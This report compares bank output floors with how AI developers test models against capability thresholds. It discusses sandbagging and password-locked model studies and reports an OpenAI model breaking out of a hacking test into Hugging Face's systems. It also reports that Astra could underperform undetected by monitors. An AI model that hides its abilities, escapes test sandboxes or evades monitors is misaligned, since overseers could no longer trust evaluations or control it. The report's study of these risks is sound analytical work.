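Some critics object that the EU applies the floor to individual subsidiaries as well as to the banking group as a whole, while Basel's rule applies only to the group. Suppose a group has two subsidiaries, each with a standardised total of 100. One has a modelled total of 60 and the other 90. The group's modelled total of 150 is above its floor of 145, so the floor has no effect. Applied separately, the floor raises the first subsidiary's total to 72.5, and the two must hold capital against a combined 162.5. Countries that host foreign subsidiaries wanted this protection because a parent bank in trouble might otherwise take capital out of those subsidiaries. EU countries can exempt subsidiaries whose parent is in the same country.

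Banks may also have to hold extra capital twice for the same weakness. A supervisor can set an additional capital requirement for a bank with a poor model, and the floor may then raise the bank's risk-weighted assets because of the same model. Arnal and Lannoo accept this complaint, but would change the additional requirements and keep the floor unchanged.

### The rules in late 2026

The countries that agreed on the floor in 2017 are applying it at very different speeds. Commission staff list the position in July 2026:

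| Jurisdiction | Floor in force | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 72.5% | Already complete |
| Canada | 67.5% | Increases frozen |
| Japan | 60% | 72.5% by 31 March 2029 |
| European Union | 55% | 72.5% by 1 January 2030 |
| United Kingdom | None | Start by January 2027, 72.5% by January 2030 |
| United States | None | No plan to adopt it |

The EU set the floor at 50% in 2025 and is raising it by five points a year until it reaches 70% in 2029. At this year's 55%, the bank in the Basel example would have a floor of 77, barely above its modelled total of 76. So the floor has hardly been tested in Europe yet, and most of the debate is about its expected effects.

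The EU has also added temporary exceptions. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor can give some companies without a credit rating a standardised weight of 65% instead of the usual 100%. To qualify, a company must have a default probability of no more than 0.5%, as estimated by the bank itself. At a bank on the floor, lowering a company's estimate from 0.6% to 0.5% would cut the capital required for a loan of 100 from 5.8 to about 3.8. The exception therefore brings the bank's own estimate back into a rule intended to limit its influence, and gives the bank the most to gain from a small understatement when a company is just above the threshold. The EU can extend the exceptions by up to four years.

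In 2026 the European Commission asked whether it should make the exceptions permanent, apply the floor only to whole groups, or change the 72.5% level. According to Arnal and Lannoo, the European Banking Federation favoured longer exceptions and a group-level floor, and to a lesser extent a lower percentage. The ECB's supervisors warned against cutting capital requirements in the name of competitiveness. In its July policy paper, the Commission promised "clear proposals" on the floor and its exceptions for company loans and mortgages. It expects to publish draft laws in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Strengthening the EU banking sector* (2026).

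The disagreement has since become more public. In October, the French supervisor called for permanent changes to the floor, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands resisted (Wilkes 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). Of the options under discussion, making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements the most by 2033, according to Walker (2026, *Rewriting the output floor*). The European Banking Authority plans to give its own advice before the end of the year (Wilkes 2026, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*). Under current law, the EU floor will rise to 60% in January.

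The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its final Basel 3.1 rules in January 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, a year later than planned. *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* (Mok, 2026) reports that Barclays expects higher risk-weighted assets, which could offset relief from its bank-specific requirement, while Lloyds expects to benefit twice.

The largest US banks currently calculate their capital requirements in two ways and apply the higher result, as described in Mondaq's *Loosening the reins*. For loans, this works like an output floor of 100%, because a bank's own model can raise its requirement but can't lower it.

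On 19 March 2026, the three federal banking regulators proposed replacing the two calculations with one. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), banks with at least $700 billion of assets would use a single approach with standardised methods and would no longer use the existing internal-model rules. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that the Federal Reserve approved the package six to one, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting. Comments closed on 18 June, and in *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), Mayer Brown expected a final version later in the year. The regulators do not appear to have issued one by early December.

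*US blows the floors off Basel III*, a Risk.net news article, says American regulators have abandoned the floors they once fought for. Barr criticised the proposal's "downward deviations" from the international agreement, while Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, rejected "blind adherence" to global standards.

For loans, however, a floor would make little difference, because a bank gains nothing by understating an estimate that doesn't affect its requirement. The Basel Committee's rules also allow a country to comply by using only standardised approaches. The drawback is that a bank with an unusually good model gets no benefit from it, and supervisors depend entirely on their own risk weights. The largest banks would still have to meet a leverage ratio.

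For trading, however, the American proposal keeps internal models without an overall floor. Arnal and Lannoo point out that the standardised figure could sometimes even act as a ceiling. If a bank's model gave 50 and the standardised approach gave 40, the bank could ask its supervisor to let it use 40. If the model gave 20, the bank could use 20, whereas a floor of 72.5% of the standardised figure, applied to trading risk alone, would require 29. In both cases the bank could end up with the lower figure, even though Begley and colleagues found that banks short of capital understated their trading risk.

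## Experiments on how the tester's effort and paymaster change the result

Supervisors restricted banks' internal models partly because even an approved model left a bank with many choices that affected its reported risk. Developers have similar choices when they test an AI model. They decide how long it may work on a task, what tools it gets, how many attempts count, and whether to test a version that refuses dangerous requests. Researchers who varied these settings have seen the same model's score rise from zero to above that of human experts. A developer could therefore get a low score without falsifying anything. A large experiment on pollution auditing in India examined a separate question, whether a tester's incentives affect the result.

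### How long the model may work

Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on each task. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was about to succeed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits well above the usual level. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The table gives the average gain from the higher limits for six models on five tests.

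| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

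The two software tests gained little partly because their usual limits were already high. McFadyen and colleagues less than doubled those limits, compared with a tenfold increase for FrontierMath. This doesn't explain HealthBench, where a limit about 600 times higher made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a plain-language account of this research, suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

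Hacking is a task of this kind, and developers have thresholds for it. AISI measures hacking ability by the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this figure from roughly 2 hours to 14. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished until it had at least 30 million tokens.

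A difference of this size could decide whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens but might solve 30% with 50 million. AISI also found that each doubling of the token limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points. In the example, that would be about 5.4 points, so the model would solve 17.5% of tasks with 10 million tokens and about 23% with 20 million. Both limits look reasonable, but if the threshold were 20%, the developer's choice between them would decide whether the model crossed it.

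Cost is a weak reason for a large developer to stop testing early, at least in hacking tests. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,550. More tasks and repeats would raise the total, but it would still be small compared with the cost of delaying a major release.

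A developer can also weaken its test by reusing last year's limit on computing. Keeping the limit makes the new model's score comparable with the old one's, but newer models tend to gain more from extra computing, so the test misses more of what they can do. AISI estimates that models' hacking ability grew about 60% faster over the past year when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

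A tester can check for this problem by plotting the score against the limit. If the score is still rising at the highest limit tested, the model could probably do better with a higher one. A flat line is more reassuring but harder to interpret, because a poor setup can also stop a model from improving.

### Tools and repeated attempts

A model usually works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on tasks such as searching the web and reading files. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a plan first, and the third added a separate role for reviewing progress. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points.

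That figure excludes attempts that a software fault spoiled. If they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so the way each scaffold organised the work may not explain the whole gap. The difference in tools matters for designing scaffolds, but it matters less for judging how much freedom a tester has, since the tester also chooses the tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was much less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, with gaps of 4 to 6 points.

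Among Anthropic's three models, the strongest gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. Careful elicitation may therefore remain necessary as models improve.

Some earlier studies found larger differences. Pimpale and colleagues, whom Starace cites, reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an even larger increase on a hacking test. In the test's original version, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

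Repeated attempts can raise a score even if the model's chance of success on each attempt stays the same. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. With ten attempts, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro.

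Whether a tester should count the best of ten attempts depends on who might misuse the model. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to discover a mistake, and may never learn what it was. Telling a model whether its answers are right can also help it. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points with that feedback and 9 points without it. A test with one attempt and no feedback could be fair for a biological threshold but badly understate a model's hacking ability.

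### Testing a model that refuses

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests usually leaves its ability to answer them in place. If a model could answer 60% of a set of weapons questions correctly but refuses 70% of them, it may score only 18%. That score is accurate for a user who accepts the refusals, but it understates what the model could do for someone who gets around them with a carefully worded prompt, or who obtains a copy of the model and retrains it.

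Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI trained a version to comply with dangerous requests, use a web browser and solve biology problems (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). On a set of written questions about making biological weapons, the ordinary version scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

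Retraining made much less difference to hacking, because the ordinary model had never refused the hacking tasks and there were no refusals to remove. It raised the model's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. None of the other methods Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a company's network probably couldn't.

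The most important setting may therefore differ between dangers. Refusals and web access mattered most for gpt-oss in biology, and letting several copies of the model vote on an answer didn't help. In AISI's hacking tests, the token limit made a large difference. A developer could spend heavily on one part of a test and still miss a crossing because of another.

OpenAI's experiment also shows that a tester who tries hard can still get a low result. The retrained gpt-oss did worse on most tests than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold. This contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss. OpenAI had a reason to welcome that result, but it had also done much more than test the version that refused.

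*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report tests from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier tests show what could happen if the safeguards failed, and the later ones show how easily someone could make them fail. In a small demonstration, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70 to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

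Testing only the two models' knowledge would have made them look equally dangerous. Like o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, so a test of compliance alone would have made those two look similar. But Gemini answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly, so o1 would probably be more useful for making a weapon if someone removed the safeguards from both.

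Developers use a capability threshold to decide whether a model needs safeguards, so the relevant test result is normally the one without them. If safeguards make the model refuse test tasks and the developer counts those refusals as evidence of low ability, it could conclude that the model doesn't need safeguards.

### Recovering abilities that a test has missed

Nobody knows a model's true ability in advance, so it is hard to tell how much a test has missed. To measure this, researchers can hide a known ability by training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They then see whether testers who don't know the password can recover the ability.

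In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide abilities on some tests by imitating a weaker model, so that their mistakes would look natural. It also gave models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the testers. The testing team had 160 hours of staff time to find the two models, but couldn't retrain any of the five.

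The testers classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagged the other three as hiding them. Changing the prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities. In a second round, with another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, the testers classified two correctly.

Retraining was much better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying the models that had hidden them. Training on a single correct worked example from the relevant test restored full performance. But the same training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't hiding anything, so the testers still misclassified three models. These errors matter less for a threshold decision, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier low score.

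However, training on examples from other tests didn't reliably work, and neither did training the models to stop refusing. The method therefore depends on having a correct answer from the same test to show the model, which may be impossible for a new kind of weapon or attack. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) had earlier reported somewhat more encouraging results. A few good examples, even from a narrow range of tasks, often recovered hidden abilities. Rewarding the model for good answers, without showing it any, also often worked but was less reliable.

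Both experiments used models deliberately trained to fail, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to fix than ones that hold back for other reasons. Their contest also had only one testing team, and its tasks had clear right answers. Models may also underperform without being trained to, or behave differently when they detect a test.

### When a low score limits the risk

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, but a developer that releases a model after a low score is treating the score as an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what must be true for this to be justified.

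If the danger comes from people misusing the model, the testers have to be at least as good at exploiting it as those people. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time testers, who are probably more numerous and individually more skilled than the lone terrorists who might use the model. If this team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. The argument is weaker against a government with its own experts and large computing budgets.

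The argument can also become outdated, because somebody may invent a better scaffold or training method after the release. A developer that keeps control of its model can repeat the tests as methods improve, and add safeguards if the results get worse. It can't do this once it has published the model for anyone to download, and no team of testers can anticipate everything the research community might discover.

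The developer must also rule out that the model is performing below its ability. Redwood Research thinks it can be enough to prompt a version of the model trained not to refuse, if that training would also have exposed and corrected the cause of any underperformance. The training would probably expose a general reluctance to help with harmful tasks, but it might not expose a tendency to fail only on one strategically important test. The developer would therefore have to train the model on that kind of task or explain why such selective failure is unlikely.

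Training on the task can also fall short, because the examples may not cover the ability in question or the people writing them may not know the best way for a model to do the task. On one test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training a model to copy the humans could have made it worse.

Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic and say that tests cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. But they accept that tests could in principle assess misuse if the testers are better than any likely attacker, which is close to Redwood Research's position. They disagree with Redwood Research mainly about AI systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. They see no way to justify an upper bound for such systems, which might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out. Redwood Research thinks whether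 a bound can be justified is an empirical question that experiments with hidden abilities can help to answer.

A published score means little unless it is reported with the model version, the tools, the limit and the number of attempts. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers should also have to explain why they believe their elicitation was adequate.

These experiments show that a developer could easily miss a crossing while reporting every score correctly, but not that any developer has chosen weak settings to avoid finding one.

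### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Hiring an outside tester doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the firm can choose a lenient tester. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have had to commission yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

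Under the old system, auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But the regulator didn't trust the reports, so it largely ignored them. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. At most factories, taking all the required measurements would have cost more than that, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

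The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
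- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

The researchers also had the agency repeat readings at some of the factories that had kept the old system, to check its accuracy. There, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because unusually clean readings would have attracted attention.

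Under the new system, the share of false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports across the two. The same people reported more honestly when the factory couldn't choose or pay them and somebody might check their work, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

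Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28% in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most. An accurate report exposed them to the regulator's harshest penalties, which were reserved for factories far above the limit. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment of auditors mandatory across the state.

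The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the repeated readings raised the chance that a false report would be discovered, while random assignment and central payment reduced what an auditor could gain from one. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but it comes from comparing reports before and after the bonus began, so it is weaker than the randomised result.

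This is stronger evidence about incentives than any of the bank studies because the trial assigned factories to each system at random. But Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, and the trial can't show whether AI developers or the testers they hire slant their results. The trial also dealt largely with false readings, which a second measurement of the same pollutant at the same place can expose. But an outside tester who repeated a developer's test with the same low token limit, on the same model that refuses the tasks, would probably get the same low score.

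## What AI developers have said and done near their thresholds

### Testimony from Anthropic and OpenAI

Only people inside a company know how it decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The most direct account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In February 2026, when the company published version 3.0 of the policy, Karnofsky wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards would be strong enough in time.

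The pressure came from two thresholds in the earlier policy. A model would cross CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach these thresholds within two years. People generally took the policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its models against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Declaring a crossing could therefore have damaged the company badly, and Karnofsky expected it to do the public little good.

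Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had actually made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky knew how the company made these decisions, and employees rarely gain by saying publicly that they felt pushed towards one answer. But he had also spent about a year arguing for the new policy, which dropped the promise to pause. A promise that distorts a company's judgment is easier to justify abandoning than one that is merely expensive, so he had a reason to emphasise the distortion.

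The claim that no call was unreasonable is weaker evidence than the admission of pressure. Most employees would say this about their own company, and it can be true even if the decisions were biased. Suppose the evidence on each of five models reasonably supports any estimate between 20% and 60% for the chance of a crossing. A company that chooses 20% every time has made five reasonable calls, but together they are heavily biased in its favour.

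In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took about a week to discover the breach. According to the Chinese journalist 杨 (Yang), in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had tools that could have detected what the model intended, but had not used them in this test because it underestimated the model. He did not mention pressure. The underestimate looks more like an honest error than a convenient reading of a result, since the breach was expensive and embarrassing for OpenAI.

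On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. A news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI said its pause that summer had hurt it competitively, and argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. Anthropic had made much the same argument in February when it dropped its promise to pause.

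### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main threshold decisions by these two companies and Google DeepMind. Most of the information comes from the companies' own documents.

| Date | Developer and threshold | Evidence | Cost of crossing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, help with known chemical or biological weapons | Tests could no longer show that the risk was low | New filters and security controls | Added safeguards as a precaution |
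| 2025 | OpenAI, High for biology | Tests could not rule out help with biological weapons | Security controls and safeguards against misuse | Rated ChatGPT Agent High |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, biology | Tests could not rule out help with biological weapons | Extra safeguards | Added safeguards as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Partly subjective assessments | A written case that the risks from misaligned models were under control | Not crossed |
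| February 2026 | OpenAI, High for hacking | Earlier models' scores had risen quickly | Security controls and safeguards against misuse | Treated a model as High for the first time |
| 2026 | Anthropic, CB-1 (Claude Mythos Preview) | The model saved even experts substantial time | Little, because the safeguards existed | Probably crossed |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, automated R&D | The pace of progress had not doubled | Outside review or delay in some circumstances | Not crossed, with less confidence than before |
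| August and September 2026 | OpenAI, Critical for hacking (Astra) | Working attacks on well-protected software | Paused training, stricter security, delayed release | Crossed |
| September and November 2026 | Anthropic, CB-2 (Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2) | For Mythos 5.1, weak ideas and poor judgment | Little for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already restricted | Not crossed |

Anthropic accounts for five of the nine rows partly because it publishes the most. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, say that no other leading AI company explains in such a structured way why it went ahead with a model. The table is a poor guide to which company has the biggest problem, because a company that published nothing wouldn't appear in it, however many crossings it had missed.

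Some of the positive decisions were precautions, not findings that a model had crossed a threshold. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after adding the safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

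When the evidence is this unclear, whether a developer adds safeguards depends on what it thinks it has to prove. If there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer will add safeguards if its rule requires them until a crossing is ruled out, but not if its rule requires proof of a crossing first. In October 2024 Anthropic adopted the first, stricter rule, which required it to make the case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Its decision on biology in May 2025 followed that rule.

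Anthropic seems to have been more lenient about AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the threshold in version 3.0 of its safety framework.

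This is more suggestive than the outcomes alone, because the same company appears to have given a model the benefit of the doubt on one threshold but not on another. However, the doubts may not have been equally large, and crossing AI R&D-4 would not have been especially burdensome. Anthropic would have had to explain how it was controlling the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, but it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which would cover much of the same material. Anthropic might still have been reluctant to declare the crossing, because the next threshold, AI R&D-5, could lead to a pause.

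Anthropic has also admitted to weak testing. In October 2024, it reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts. The company believed the risk of substantially underestimating the model's abilities was low. It disclosed the problem itself, so outsiders know more about its lapses than about those of a company that kept quiet.

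Even after a developer accepts that a model needs safeguards, it may not apply them everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology safeguards. Anthropic also disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report.

### Why OpenAI declared an expensive crossing

OpenAI's first threshold for hacking, called High, was one it could cross with fairly little disruption. *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, a news story reposted by Briefly, reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 76%. OpenAI started preparing as though every new model could reach High. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and kept releasing more capable ones with stronger safeguards.

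Crossing the Critical threshold was more disruptive because it required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went beyond the August warning by announcing that Astra had reached the threshold.

The evidence that Astra could find and exploit software flaws was strong. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed it to attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra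 built one attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

OpenAI had little room to interpret these results in its own favour, because an attack on a computer either works or fails. There is no such quick check on whether a model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist. Plosser and Santos found a similar pattern in banking. A shortage of capital affected banks' risk estimates most for private companies, which outsiders know less about. A developer may find it easier to miss an expensive crossing in biology or AI research than in hacking.

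The crossing also disrupted OpenAI less than it might have. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The Critical designation allowed OpenAI to sell the model once it judged the safeguards sufficient. The company lost weeks of work and had to pay for continuous monitoring. Karnofsky had feared that a crossing at Anthropic could mean a pause of years.

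In February, Karnofsky predicted that no leading developer would unilaterally slow development significantly because of a policy like this. Six months later OpenAI did slow down, though partly because of the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

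Astra may also make future tests harder to interpret. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on purpose, could do so without being detected by monitors. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra was doing this in ordinary tests, and found it more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. But as models get better at hiding their abilities, a low score becomes weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold.

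### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but protection against theft by state-backed hackers became a recommendation for the whole industry.

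The earlier promise had always allowed exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second widened this to include cases where a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that many people still understood the promise as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. It had hoped clear test results would persuade governments to act, but the results were ambiguous and the American government had turned to competition and growth. The company also cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the strongest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the future safeguards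 so loosely that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown convincingly that the company took a danger seriously, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would do the same. They became more positive after studying the new policy. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it won't honour. They still worry, among other things, that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

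Their defence and Karnofsky's testimony support the same conclusion, because a promise can distort a company's tests even if nobody expects the company to keep it. Employees may look for reasons to find a model safe so that the company never has to break the promise openly. Making the consequences of a crossing less severe for the company should reduce this temptation, but a declared crossing would then do less to protect the public.

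In Version 3.0, Anthropic also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the dangers its policy covered. It removed an earlier reference to hacking, which it had been assessing but had never set a formal threshold for. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and suggest that the company may have decided these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Anthropic therefore had no threshold for hacking in its main policy when OpenAI declared its first Critical crossing. A developer cannot declare a crossing where it has no threshold, so comparing companies by the number of crossings they declare can be misleading.

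### Redefining the remaining thresholds

Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research several times in 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Williams and Freund note that the company had previously measured AI R&D-5 this way, so the change removed AI R&D-4, the earlier and easier threshold to cross.

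In April, after readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic specified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of how demanding this threshold is. If a year of ordinary progress is equivalent to multiplying the computing power behind a model by 9, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

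The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the usual pace. Anthropic would not treat this as a crossing, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without the tools. It reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress does not suggest further acceleration. A model can also cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, which is far more demanding than replacing one entry-level researcher.

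Anthropic's reasoning makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway improvement, but removing AI R&D-4 was a loss for anyone who wants early warning that AI is taking over research. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds or ones that are easier to measure.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered events up to 15 July, a week after the latest revision took effect (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the automated R&D threshold. METR (2026) had reviewed that judgment in the company's February report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The assessment included Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic did not plan to sell.

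A LessWrong essay, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, observes that the same report showed capabilities growing faster than a straight line without meeting Anthropic's definition of a doubling. These findings can both be true, because something that grows ninefold every year rises ever more steeply on an ordinary graph even though its growth rate stays the same. A reader therefore can't tell from a steep graph whether the company has crossed its threshold. That depends on Anthropic's estimates of the normal rate and of how much AI contributed to any increase.

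The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons changed in May. In version 3.0, a model could cross it by significantly helping a team that already had experts make a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under the current definition, the model must contribute more, by being able to stand in for scarce specialists, but the weapon only has to be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

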